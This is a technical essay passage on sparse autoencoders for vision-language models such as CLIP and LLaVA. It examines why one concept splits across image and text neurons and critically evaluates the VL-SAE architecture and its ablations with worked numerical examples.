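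*Two Effects, One Trigger* attributes the gap to the information imbalance. Because captions leave out so much, the model can only bring matched pairs so close, and it lowers its loss further by making images and texts less similar in general. The paper supports this with experiments that vary the imbalance in synthetic and real data.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found a structure much like the toy example in six contrastive models. They trained sparse autoencoders with a small penalty that encourages matched pairs to have similar codes, then removed the neurons active for only one modality. The image and text regions merged, and the representations remained useful for matching images with captions. Their measure of lost retrieval performance was at most 0.021 for five of the models and 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32.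 Shifting the two regions so that their averages coincided did not close the gap, so the gap is more complicated than the single offset in the toy example.

A fixed cutoff, such as counting an image and a caption as the same in meaning when their similarity reaches 0.5, therefore makes little sense for a dictionary. The similarity of a true pair has to be compared with the similarities of wrong pairs from the same two modalities.

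### Does the module create the agreement it finds?

A module trained to align images with captions might produce agreement that LLaVA itself lacks. Shen and colleagues' design partly addresses this problem because its reconstruction terms preserve the information in the original vectors, so the module can't simply discard everything in an image that the caption doesn't mention.

But a module can preserve information and still change which images and captions are similar. Suppose LLaVA represented beach photographs as (1, 0) and city photographs as (0, 1), but beach captions as (0, 1) and city captions as (1, 0). Every true pair would have a cosine similarity of 0, and every wrong pair 1. The module's caption encoder could swap the two numbers, and its caption decoder could swap them back. Reconstruction would be perfect, and every true pair would have a cosine similarity of 1 after encoding.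 LLaVA would distinguish beaches from cities in both modalities, but the link between photographs and captions would come from the module.

The ablation doesn't show whether LLaVA or the module matched the images with the captions. Its scores come from a separate OpenCLIP model that examines the top images and captions, so a module that matched beaches with cities would score poorly. But a module that correctly matched beach photographs with beach captions would score well even if LLaVA had not matched them.

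Other experiments, which trained no alignment module, suggest that some of the agreement exists beforehand. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) used a generative model's output layer to find which words its image patches were closest to. In LLaVA and in Chameleon, another such model, the nouns of the matching caption scored higher than those of an unrelated caption. Wybitul and colleagues took Gemma 3's vector for a word and optimised an image until its representation pointed in the same direction. When told to look for an animal, GPT-5 recognised the intended one in more than half of the images optimised at layer 1. Neither experiment shows that LLaVA's layer 29 already has the agreement that VL-SAE reports for thousands of individual neurons.

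Dhimoïla and colleagues tested their penalty on artificial data with known concepts. When a shared concept had different directions in the two modalities, the dictionary recovered with the penalty was about as accurate as an ordinary one. They take this as evidence that the penalty does not create false shared neurons. The result is mildly reassuring about alignment training in general, but their penalty was deliberately weak, and a full contrastive loss with separate encoders can rearrange the vectors much more.

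A more direct check would be to reassign the captions to images at random, retrain the auxiliary autoencoder and the dictionary with all other settings unchanged, and score the result in the same way. If the scores stayed as high as before, the agreement would be a product of the training procedure, whereas a drop would show that it depends on real correspondences between images and captions. Shen and colleagues do not report such a control. In the nearest published comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model an image from a different question. The median similarity of the best-matching directions fell from 0.705 to 0.664, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.1%. That test changes the model's input rather than its training, but it shows how little a similarity score can change when the image is wrong.

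Shuffling would not resolve the beach and city example, because the module needs true pairs to learn the swap and would fail without them. To find out how much of the link comes from LLaVA, researchers could train the same module on image vectors from a vision model and caption vectors from a language model that had never been trained together. If it aligned those just as well, its success on LLaVA would be little evidence of LLaVA's own alignment. They would also need to extract LLaVA's caption vectors without the image present. When a caption follows an image in the same input, its tokens can carry information from the image, so the two vectors may match for reasons unrelated to the caption's words.

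## Why one concept ends up on two neurons

A shared sparse autoencoder trained only on reconstruction may use one neuron for a photograph of a beach and another for the word "beach". Researchers call this a modality split.

### Complete and partial splits

Kaushik and colleagues define an extreme version that applies to a whole dictionary. Suppose we write an image representation and a text representation as combinations of at most K dictionary vectors each. The dictionary is modality-split if the two combinations never have a vector in common, whichever image, text and combinations we choose:

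active neurons(image) ∩ active neurons(text) = ∅

The definition covers all images and texts, not only matched pairs, so a single neuron that fires on one photograph and one unrelated caption violates it.

Real dictionaries are only partly split. In a completely split dictionary, the codes of an image and a text would always have a cosine similarity of 0, so nobody could use them to pick the right class name for a photograph. Kaushik and colleagues tried this with a standard TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP. The codes gave the right name for 30.3% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's original vectors. The autoencoder had lost much of the link between images and text, though imperfect reconstruction, rather than a split, may explain some of that loss.

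They also counted how many neurons fired at least once on held-out images, on held-out captions, or on both. SigLIP2 and AIMv2 are other vision-language models. CC3M is a collection of captioned web images, and COCO is a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

| Model and data | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
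| AIMv2, CC3M | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| CLIP, COCO | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |

Of the neurons that fired at all, 46% fired on both images and captions for SigLIP2, 82% for AIMv2 and 66% for CLIP. These figures understate the split, because a neuron that fires on 900 images and one caption counts as shared.

### How strongly a neuron favours one modality

The modality score takes account of how much a neuron fires. It comes from *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, which examined CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 using 600,000 representations of COCO images and captions:

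modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A neuron that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0. A neuron with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.75.

In all four models, the scores clustered at the two extremes, with fewer neurons near 0.5. The paper shows this in histograms but doesn't give exact shares. The pattern was stronger when the researchers weighted each neuron by its average activation, which they call its energy. Almost all of the energy was in neurons that responded almost only to one modality, so the shared neurons contribute little to reconstruction.

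An unbalanced training set could produce this pattern, so the researchers varied the mix from five images per text to five texts per image. The numbers of image and text neurons changed with the mix, but the neurons with the most energy stayed much the same.

A neuron can score near 0.5 without having a single meaning. For example, a hypothetical neuron that fires on photographs of beaches and on captions about tax returns could score exactly 0.5.

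The same paper uses the Bridge Score to find pairs of neurons that link the two modalities. For neuron i on images and neuron j on text, the score is:

Bᵢⱼ = average of (activation of i on the image × activation of j on its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The average runs over matched pairs, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the dictionary vectors. Suppose 10% of pairs are about beaches, an image neuron has an activation of 1 on every beach photograph, and a text neuron has an activation of 1 on every beach caption. If their dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the Bridge Score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. In CLIP, the score linked a text neuron for bananas to image neurons for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. A concept can therefore have separate neurons for images and text, and one text neuron may correspond to several image neurons.

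The Bridge Score has two weaknesses. The averaged product is not a correlation, so two neurons that fire on almost everything can score highly. The cosine term lowers the score of two neurons that stand for the same concept but whose vectors point in different directions. If the vectors are perpendicular, the score is 0 however reliably the neurons fire together.

### How the selection rule can separate images from text

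Some neurons fire for only one modality even though their dictionary vectors hardly distinguish images from text. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* tested this by projecting representations onto each dictionary vector and using the projection to guess whether the input was an image or text. For many neurons, the guesses were barely better than chance.

According to the paper, one concept can end up on two neurons because neurons compete to be active. Suppose a beach neuron has a raw score of 0.8 on both a photograph and its caption. If the cutoff is 0.7 on the photograph and 0.9 on the caption, the neuron fires only on the photograph. The paper illustrates this effect but doesn't isolate it in an experiment. Another possible cause is the encoder's separate weights, which can be sensitive to modality even when the dictionary vector is not.

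If competition matters, a different way of selecting neurons should change the split. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects neurons one at a time:

1. Find the dictionary vector that best matches the representation.
2. Subtract that vector's contribution.
3. Find the vector that best matches what is left, and repeat.

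TopK, by contrast, scores every neuron against the original representation, so it can select several neurons that describe the same part of it. In an invented example, a beach photograph is represented as (1, 0, 2) and its caption as (1, 0, −2). The first number encodes the beach and the third encodes the modality.

| Neuron | Dictionary vector | Score on photograph | Score on caption |
|---|---|---|---|
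| Beach | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Photo A | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Photo B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Text A | (0, 0, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| Text B | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 1.6 |

With two active neurons allowed, TopK selects Photo A and Photo B for the photograph and Text A and Text B for the caption, so the two codes share no neurons. Matching pursuit also selects Photo A first, but subtracting its contribution leaves (1, 0, 0). Photo B now scores 0, and matching pursuit selects the beach neuron second. For the caption, it selects Text A and then the beach neuron, so the two codes share a neuron. A trained TopK dictionary might well avoid such redundant vectors, but the example shows how the selection rule alone can split one concept across two neurons.

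Costa and colleagues tested autoencoders for CLIP on equal numbers of COCO images and captions. In standard autoencoders, the neurons had modality scores near 0 and 1, as in the earlier work. With matching pursuit, the scores were spread much more evenly, and many neurons fell in the middle. Results were similar for AIMv2, SigLIP and SigLIP2. They hypothesize that the first steps of matching pursuit account for modality-specific information, which leaves shared content for later steps.

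Both methods used the same representations, so the vision-language model cannot be the only cause of the split. Costa and colleagues call the shared neurons genuinely multimodal, but the modality score does not measure meaning. Some of these neurons could be correcting small errors left by earlier steps, in both images and captions, without representing any shared concept.

### Reconstruction does not reward sharing

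Kaushik and colleagues argue that a split is partly a product of training on reconstruction alone. They support this with a theorem about n matched pairs of representations, all of length 1. It has two premises:

- The cosine similarity of every matched pair exceeds some positive number c.
- A modality-split dictionary of p vectors reconstructs every representation exactly, using at most K active neurons and no negative activations.

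By the theorem, a dictionary of p + n vectors can also reconstruct everything exactly, with at most K + 1 active neurons per input, while ensuring that every matched pair shares at least one active neuron.

The proof starts from the fact that an image and its caption have a positive cosine similarity. This similarity is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of the cosines between the image's active dictionary vectors and the caption's, so at least one pair of vectors must have a positive cosine. The proof then rewrites the caption's representation, using the image's vector from that pair for the part where the two vectors overlap and a new vector for the remainder.

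In a two-dimensional example, a beach photograph is the vector (1, 0), its caption is (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains both vectors. The split codes are (1, 0) for the photograph and (0, 1) for the caption, so they share no neuron. Adding a third vector, (0, 1), to the dictionary allows the caption to be written as 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). The new codes are (1, 0, 0) for the photograph and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the caption. Both now use the first neuron, and the reconstruction error is still zero.

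The appendix repeats this step for each training pair, adding one dictionary vector each time, so the n in p + n is one new vector per pair. Kaushik and colleagues trained their main CLIP autoencoders, which have 8,192 neurons, on CC3M, a dataset of nearly 3 million pairs. A dictionary that needed a new vector for each pair would be closer to a list of the training data than to a list of concepts.

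The construction sometimes needs fewer new vectors. Each new vector depends only on the two overlapping dictionary vectors, so if thousands of beach pairs use the same image and text vectors, one new vector is enough for all of them. The proof includes no estimate of how often this would happen.

The shared neuron also may not represent what the image and caption have in common. It can be any image neuron whose vector overlaps with one of the caption's vectors, and its activation on the caption may be tiny. Sharing requires an extra active neuron, which TopK may not allow. The theorem therefore shows that a dictionary can have shared neurons and zero reconstruction error if it is allowed to grow. It doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists, or why training would produce one that splits a concept across two neurons. Stronger evidence would have to come from comparing dictionaries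 of the same size trained differently, for example with penalties on mismatched pairs.

### One concept, two directions

Another explanation, from *Same Concept, Different Directions*, is that a concept has different directions in image and text representations. If so, a shared neuron would be a compromise between the two, and separate neurons would reconstruct the representations better.

To measure the difference, the researchers used COCO and four models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2) and trained one autoencoder on images and another on captions, each with 8,192 neurons and 8 active at a time. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between every image neuron and every text neuron across matched pairs, treating a high correlation as a sign that the two neurons stand for the same concept. They also calculated the cosine distance between the two neurons' dictionary vectors,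 which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Neurons with higher correlations tended to have closer directions. But even where the correlation was 0.8 or more, the distances clustered around a value clearly above zero in all four models. The larger versions of the models showed the same pattern.

Image neuron 1789 and text neuron 1654 both respond to baseball. Their correlation is 0.67, but their cosine distance is 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. Two neurons for policemen have a cosine distance of 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees.

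A corollary in the same paper describes how such differences would affect a shared autoencoder. It assumes n concepts, each with one direction for images and one for text, and an autoencoder with at least 2n neurons. As concepts become very rare, the reconstruction loss is lowest, to a close approximation, when each of the 2n directions has its own dictionary vector and any other neurons go unused, so a concept whose image and text directions differ has two neurons.

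When concepts are rare, an input that contains any concept almost always contains just one, so the loss is roughly the sum of the errors on 2n separate directions. Giving each direction its own vector makes every error zero. In the two-dimensional example, separate vectors reconstruct the photograph (1, 0) and the caption (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The best single shared vector lies halfway between them, at about (0.894, 0.447), and leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each. Kaushik and colleagues' construction avoids this error by activating a second neuron for the caption, but the autoencoder in the corollary allows only one active neuron per input.

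If a dictionary has fewer than 2n neurons, some directions must share a neuron. The paper proves that the best grouping depends on how well one vector can represent several directions, which favours grouping directions separated by small angles over directions with the same meaning. Beach photographs might then share a neuron with desert photographs instead of with the word "beach". Nobody knows n, the number of concepts, for a real model, so we can't tell whether a given dictionary has more or fewer than 2n neurons.

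Even with plenty of neurons, training doesn't always produce the split that the corollary predicts. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, half of them shared by both modalities, an autoencoder with 8,192 neurons tended to merge a concept's two directions when they were close but not identical.

The assumption that concepts appear one at a time also matters. In the earlier toy model of the modality gap, a beach photograph was (1, 0, 1) and a city photograph was (0, 1, 1), where the third number encodes the modality. A photograph of a beach in a city would be (1, 1, 1). Separate "beach photograph" and "city photograph" vectors can't reconstruct this exactly because each adds its own modality component. Their best combination leaves a squared error of 1/3. Three vectors for beach, city and photograph reconstruct it perfectly, and captions can also use the beach and city vectors.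 Inputs with several concepts therefore favour shared neurons if the difference between modalities is constant. The corollary instead assumes that the difference is part of each concept's direction and grows with the concept's strength.

### Are dictionary vectors good enough estimates?

The measured distances are between dictionary vectors, which only estimate the model's own directions. Errors in those estimates could separate two vectors even if the model uses the same direction for both.

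Retraining shows how large the errors might be. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 representations, changing only the random seed, and matched their neurons as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched dictionary vectors was 0.16 across all 4,096 neurons, but 0.92 across the 512 neurons with the most energy, which accounted for about 99% of the total energy.

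As a cosine distance, that is 0.84 for all neurons and 0.08 for the strongest 512, and the baseball distance of 0.42 lies between the two. If the baseball neurons are as reproducible as the strongest 512, their distance is much too large to be noise from training. If they belong to the unstable majority, two autoencoders trained on the same data could easily differ by more. *Same Concept, Different Directions* doesn't report how reproducible the two neurons are. The comparison is also rough, because the retraining study matched neurons by direction, the baseball neurons were paired by activity, and the autoencoders had different sizes and sparsity rules.

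The two baseball neurons may also represent slightly different concepts. Their correlation of 0.67 means that one neuron's activity accounts for about 45% of the variance in the other's. The image neuron might respond mainly to batters, and the text neuron to any mention of a game. We would then expect their directions to differ even if the model encodes any given concept the same way for images and text. This is less of a concern for pairs with correlations above 0.8.

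A harder problem is that a dictionary vector can also encode what usually appears with a concept. Photographs of baseball usually show grass and fences, which captions rarely mention. With only 8 active neurons per input, one neuron may have to cover both baseball and grass. Suppose the baseball direction is (1, 0, 0) in both modalities, but the image neuron's vector is proportional to (1, 0.85, 0) because of the grass, and the text neuron's to (1, 0, 0.85) because of words that often accompany baseball. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1/1.7225, or 0.58, so their cosine distance is 0.42. This matches the reported value, even though baseball has the same direction in both modalities.

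Finding the pattern in four models doesn't rule this out, because captions omit background details whichever model encodes them. Dhimoïla and colleagues matched images with captions successfully without the single-modality neurons, so a good deal of shared content must lie along directions that both modalities use. This also counts against large differences for every concept. The measurements make it plausible that some concepts have different directions in images and text, but they aren't precise enough to show how much those directions differ or how much of the split this difference causes.

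A control within one modality could test whether training noise explains the distances between images and text. Researchers could train two image autoencoders from different seeds, pair their neurons by correlation, and measure the distances between dictionary vectors in the same way. If highly correlated neurons were almost 0 apart, training noise could not explain the distances between images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* reports no such control. COCO also has several captions for each image, so researchers could train one autoencoder on one set of captions and another on a second set, then pair their neurons across images. Different captions of the same photograph mention different details, and any distance between the paired neurons would show how much of the effect arises without a change of modality.

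## Building consistent activation into the encoder: VL-SAE

VL-SAE, which Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tries to prevent the modality split by changing the network rather than the loss. Its encoder activates neurons according to distance, and it has one decoder for images and another for text. The training loss contains only reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x̂ᵥ − xᵥ‖² + ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖²

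Here xᵥ and xₜ are the representations of an image and a caption (for LLaVA, after the auxiliary autoencoder has aligned them). No term compares the image's active neurons with the caption's, so if an image and its caption activate the same neurons, the cause must be the architecture or the representations.

The first term depends only on images and the second only on captions, so shuffling the captions among the images would leave the total loss unchanged. VL-SAE therefore can't learn from its own training pairs which captions belong to which images. For OpenCLIP, any such link must already exist in the model's representations, but for LLaVA it may come from the auxiliary autoencoder, which does train on pairs.

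### From distance to activation

In an ordinary encoder, a neuron with a very long weight vector can get a high score even when its direction matches the input poorly. VL-SAE removes the effect of length by scaling both the representation x and the weight vector w to length 1. It then measures the straight-line distance between them. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance is:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

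The distance g is the square root of this, and it ranges from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. Since a closer neuron should be more active, Shen and colleagues subtract the distance from 2:

activation = 2 − g(x, w) = 2 − √(2 − 2cos(x, w))

A neuron whose weight vector points in the same direction as the input has an activation of 2. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 the activation is 1, and for perpendicular vectors it is still 0.59. It reaches zero only when the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so nearly every neuron has a positive activation on every input, and only TopK makes the code sparse.

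The encoder ignores length, so the representations (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) get identical codes, and no decoder can reconstruct both exactly. Losing length matters less if the direction carries the information used for matching, as in contrastive models.

### What the triangle inequality guarantees

Distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined. Apply it to an image, its caption and a neuron's weight vector. The caption's distance from the weight vector is at most the image's distance from it plus the distance between image and caption, and the same holds with image and caption swapped. Therefore:

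|g(xᵥ, w) − g(xₜ, w)| ≤ g(xᵥ, xₜ)

The same limit applies to activations because the constant 2 cancels when we subtract one from the other. Before TopK, a neuron's activations for an image and its caption differ by at most √(2 − 2cos(xᵥ, xₜ)).

How much this restricts a neuron depends on how widely activations vary. The formula allows values from 0 to 2, but real values probably cover much less of that range. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 has 1,024 output dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. If the 8,192 weight vectors of its dictionary pointed in random directions, an input's activations would run only from about 0.50 to 0.67. Training should widen that range, but Shen and colleagues don't report by how much. If cosines ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, activations would range from 0.52 to 1.11.

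| Cosine of image and caption | Largest possible difference | Share of the full range (2) | Share of the illustrative range (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 10% | 34% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 22% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 1.18 | 59% | 201% |

The limit constrains activations meaningfully at 0.98 but only weakly at 0.30, where a neuron could have the highest activation in the illustrative range on the image and the lowest on the caption.

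For OpenCLIP, 0.30 is probably the more realistic figure. Shen and colleagues averaged the ViT-H/14 representations of each VL-SAE neuron's top images, did the same for its top captions, and found a mean cosine similarity of only 0.21 between the two averages. The method treats these images and captions as sharing a concept, although they aren't matched pairs. For LLaVA, the auxiliary autoencoder may produce higher values, though its contrastive loss does not require a cosine near 1.

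Shen and colleagues also argue that only semantically similar inputs can be close to the same weight vector. This uses the triangle inequality the other way round, since an image and a caption that are both close to the weight vector must be close to each other. Two inputs that each give a neuron an activation of 1.8 are at most 0.4 apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92. At an activation of 1.0, however, each input is at a distance of 1 from the weight vector, and the resulting limit of 2 doesn't exclude any pair of inputs. TopK selects the 256 nearest neurons even if all of them are far away, so it doesn't ensure closeness either.

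### Similar activations can still select different neurons

The limit applies to activations before TopK, whereas a dictionary entry depends on which neurons survive it. Take four neurons and an image-caption pair with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and let k be 2:

| Neuron | Activation on image | Activation on caption | Image after TopK | Caption after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0 |
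| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |

Before selection, each neuron's activations on the image and the caption differ by at most 0.06, within the limit of 0.20. After selection, however, the image and the caption have no active neuron in common, and neuron 1's activation is 1.02 on one and 0 on the other.

The triangle inequality does guarantee that a neuron far enough above the cutoff on the image also fires on the caption. Between the image and the caption, its activation can fall by at most the limit, and an unselected neuron's can rise by at most the same amount. A neuron is therefore certain to fire on both if its activation on the image exceeds that of every unselected neuron by more than twice the limit. Suppose the highest unselected activation on the image is 1.0. For a pair with a cosine of 0.98, any neuron above 1.40 is certain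 to fire on both. At 0.90, it would have to exceed 1.89, which requires a weight vector pointing almost exactly at the image. At 0.30, it would have to exceed 3.37, which is impossible because the maximum activation is 2.

So the architecture can guarantee that two representations share neurons only when they are nearly identical, and even then it guarantees only the strongest neurons. Whether less similar pairs share neurons has to be measured. Kaushik and colleagues found with CLIP that in ordinary autoencoders they often don't. Shen and colleagues show examples of concepts that an image and its caption both activate, but they don't report how many of the 256 neurons a pair shares on average. By chance alone, two random selections of 256 neurons would share an average of 8 in a dictionary of 8,192 neurons, and 2 in LLaVA's dictionary of 32,768.

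### Is distance better than cosine?

VL-SAE calculates activations from a distance based on the cosine, rather than using the cosine itself, because cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality. According to Shen and colleagues, this means two very similar representations might have quite different cosine similarities to the same weight vector.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The following derivation is not in their paper. Let u, v and w be the image, caption and weight vector, all scaled to length 1:

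|cos(u, w) − cos(v, w)| = |(u − v) · w| ≤ ‖u − v‖ × ‖w‖ = √(2 − 2cos(u, v))

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The final expression is the same limit that applies to VL-SAE's activations. Cosines also cover a range of 2, from −1 to 1, so the limit is just as tight relative to the possible values.

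With fixed weights, TopK also selects the same neurons in both encoders, because the activation 2 − √(2 − 2cos) always rises with the cosine. For example, cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become activations of 1.11, 1.00 and 0.90. The inputs that activate a neuron also keep their order, so its top images and captions stay the same. Replacing distance with cosine in a trained VL-SAE's encoder would therefore leave its dictionary unchanged.

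Any benefit of distance must therefore come from the weights that training finds. Distance could affect them in at least two ways. First, it changes the values passed to the decoder. For neurons with cosines of 0.5 and 0.1, a cosine encoder passes on those same values, a ratio of five to one, while the distance encoder passes on 1.00 and 0.66, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. Weaker neurons thus contribute more to the reconstruction than they would with a cosine encoder.

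Using distance instead of cosine also changes the strength of the training signal. When the cosine changes slightly, the activation changes by 1/g times that amount, where g is the distance. This factor is 0.71 for a perpendicular weight vector, 1 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.24 at 0.9. For a cosine encoder it is always 1. A neuron that already matches an input well is therefore more sensitive to changes in direction, which might help it specialise.

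Nobody has tested either explanation on VL-SAE. An encoder that uses 1 + cos would help tell them apart, because its activations also run from 0 to 2 but its sensitivity is constant. If it performed as well as the distance encoder, the larger values would be enough to explain the gain, but if it performed worse, the changing sensitivity would be the more likely cause.

### Why there are two decoders

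With a single decoder, an image and a caption that have the same code also have the same reconstruction. But images and captions occupy different regions, so their codes must carry some information about modality for both to be reconstructed accurately. In the toy model of the modality gap, the beach photograph is at (1, 0, 1) and the beach caption is at (1, 0, −1). If both have the same code, the best common reconstruction is (1, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1 on each.

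VL-SAE's two decoders read the same set of neurons:

x̂ᵥ = Dᵥ(hᵥ), x̂ₜ = Dₜ(hₜ)

Each neuron has two dictionary vectors, one for images and one for captions. The beach neuron can contribute (1, 0, 1) to an image and (1, 0, −1) to a caption, and both reconstructions are exact. This partly answers the objection from *Same Concept, Different Directions* that a shared neuron has to compromise between two directions. That paper's theory gives a neuron a single vector for encoding and decoding in both modalities, so its prediction of a split does not carry over to VL-SAE. However, the encoder still has to recognise both versions of the concept with a single weight vector.

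Separate decoders remove the penalty for sharing a neuron between images and captions, but they don't reward sharing. A dictionary with one neuron for beach photographs and another for beach captions would also reconstruct both perfectly. The decoders can also map the same neuron to different concepts. If a neuron fired on beach photographs and on captions about tax returns, the image decoder could learn to produce beaches and the text decoder tax returns, without increasing the reconstruction error. Only the encoder makes this difficult, because the same weight vector would have to be close to both.

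The position of the weight vector then matters more than the triangle inequality does. In the toy model, compare a weight vector at (1, 0, 0), midway between the beach photograph and its caption, with one at (1, 0, 1), exactly on the photograph:

| Input | Activation, midway weight | Activation, photograph weight |
|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| Beach caption | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| City photograph | 0.59 | 1.00 |
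| City caption | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The midway neuron responds equally to both beach inputs and much less to the city ones. The other neuron responds more strongly to a photograph of a city than to a caption about a beach. The beach pair has a cosine similarity of 0, so the triangle inequality allows a difference of up to 1.41, and both neurons stay within that limit.

VL-SAE seems to learn encoder weights that lie midway between the image and text representations. Shen and colleagues plotted the representations and the encoder's weight vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and most weight vectors lay midway between the image and text regions. The plot is only suggestive, because t-SNE does not preserve large distances reliably. A weight vector between the two regions also need not lie between an image and a caption with the same meaning.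 But midway weights would explain consistent activation even where the guarantee is weak.

A plausible reason that reconstruction alone leads to midway weights is that one shared neuron can replace two separate ones, which frees a neuron for another concept. Separate decoders allow this without extra error. The pressure toward sharing may be weak, though. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added a deliberately weak penalty for dissimilar codes, one measure of sharing rose more than tenfold, but reconstruction was nearly identical. An ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction loss therefore hardly distinguishes a dictionary with many shared neurons from one with few.

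*SAVERA* also combines a shared sparse encoder with separate decoders, but adds losses that align whole image-caption pairs and individual neurons. It does so on the grounds that a neuron used for both modalities may not mean the same thing in each.

### Training and the architectural ablation

Shen and colleagues trained VL-SAE on four-fifths of the pairs in CC3M and kept the rest for testing. They gave every dictionary eight times as many neurons as the representation has dimensions and set k to 256. Training ran for ten epochs in batches of 512, or roughly 47,000 steps, with the vision-language models frozen.

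The resulting networks are small compared with the models they describe. For ViT-H/14, the encoder and the two decoders are matrices with about 8.4 million parameters each. Together they have 25 million, compared with roughly a billion for the combined system. The LLaVA version, including the auxiliary autoencoder, has 467 million. Running it alongside LLaVA lowers throughput from 11.34 to 10.69 samples per second.

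To find out which parts of the design matter, Shen and colleagues started with a standard shared autoencoder and changed one component at a time. They scored each version by within-neuron and between-neuron similarity. The results for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 were:

| Version | Within-neuron | Between-neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 0.1890 | 0.1688 | 0.0202 |
| With cosine encoder | 0.1891 | 0.1518 | 0.0373 |
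| With distance encoder | 0.2016 | 0.1357 | 0.0659 |
| With distance encoder and separate decoders | 0.2134 | 0.1149 | 0.0985 |

The difference between the scores grows almost fivefold. More than two-thirds of that growth comes from lower similarity between neurons, so VL-SAE's entries improve more by becoming distinct from one another than by matching their own images and captions more closely. The cosine encoder does not improve the match within a neuron.

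The gains were smaller on LLaVA, where every version from this point on includes the auxiliary autoencoder. The difference was 0.0184 with the standard encoder, 0.0201 with the cosine encoder and 0.0374 with the distance encoder. Adding separate decoders to the distance encoder raised it to 0.0429, a much smaller improvement than on OpenCLIP. Perhaps the auxiliary autoencoder had already removed much of the difference between image and text vectors, since it has its own encoder and decoder for each modality.

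Shen and colleagues report no error bars, citing the practice of earlier studies, so we can only judge roughly whether these changes exceed chance variation. When they evaluated between 100 and 500 neurons on a smaller model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, no score varied by more than 0.0081. By that standard, the distance encoder and the separate decoders clearly improved both scores on ViT-H/14. On LLaVA, the only change larger than 0.0081 came from the distance encoder, which raised within-neuron similarity from 0.2103 to 0.2216.

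This standard covers only the choice of neurons to score, not differences between training runs, which can be substantial. *Same Concept, Different Directions* trained each of its autoencoders three times on CC3M. One version ranked the right caption first for an average of 4.7% of COCO images, with a reported spread of ±1.9 points. The method and score are different there, but the spread shows why a single run can mislead.

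Another reason to treat the ViT-H/14 results with caution is that ViT-H/14 was also the model that scored the dictionary. An encoder that groups images and captions by their closeness in ViT-H/14's space has an advantage when the test measures closeness in that same space, even where the space represents meaning badly. The LLaVA comparison is fairer in this respect.

The distance encoder is thus the best-supported component across the two models. Shen and colleagues attribute its gain to the triangle inequality, but this doesn't explain the gain, because the same limit applies to the cosine encoder. The gain may well be real and due to the changes in training described above. Shen and colleagues added separate decoders only after the distance encoder, so we don't know how much two decoders would help a standard encoder, or whether the distance encoder would still matter with two decoders.

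VL-SAE also leaves fewer neurons unused. On LLaVA, it has 15 dead neurons, compared with 46 for a standard shared autoencoder and 54 for separate autoencoders, but this difference matters little in practice for dictionaries of this size.

### More data, and TopK against L1

Shen and colleagues also trained VL-SAE on different fractions of CC3M:

| Share of CC3M | Within-neuron | Between-neuron | Difference |
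|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2029 | 0.1597 | 0.0432 |
| 30% | 0.2129 | 0.1306 | 0.0823 |
| 50% | 0.2196 | 0.1260 | 0.0936 |
| 70% | 0.2222 | 0.1256 | 0.0966 |
| 100% | 0.2299 | 0.1220 | 0.1079 |

Both scores improve at every step, with the largest gain between 10% and 30%. The cause could be more varied data or more training. If every version ran for ten epochs, the one with the least data took about 4,700 steps. Training on 10% of the data for ten times as many epochs would separate the effects of variety and training length. Shen and colleagues don't name the model used in this experiment, and the scores for the full dataset don't match those of either dictionary in the ablation, so the scores can only be safely compared within the table.

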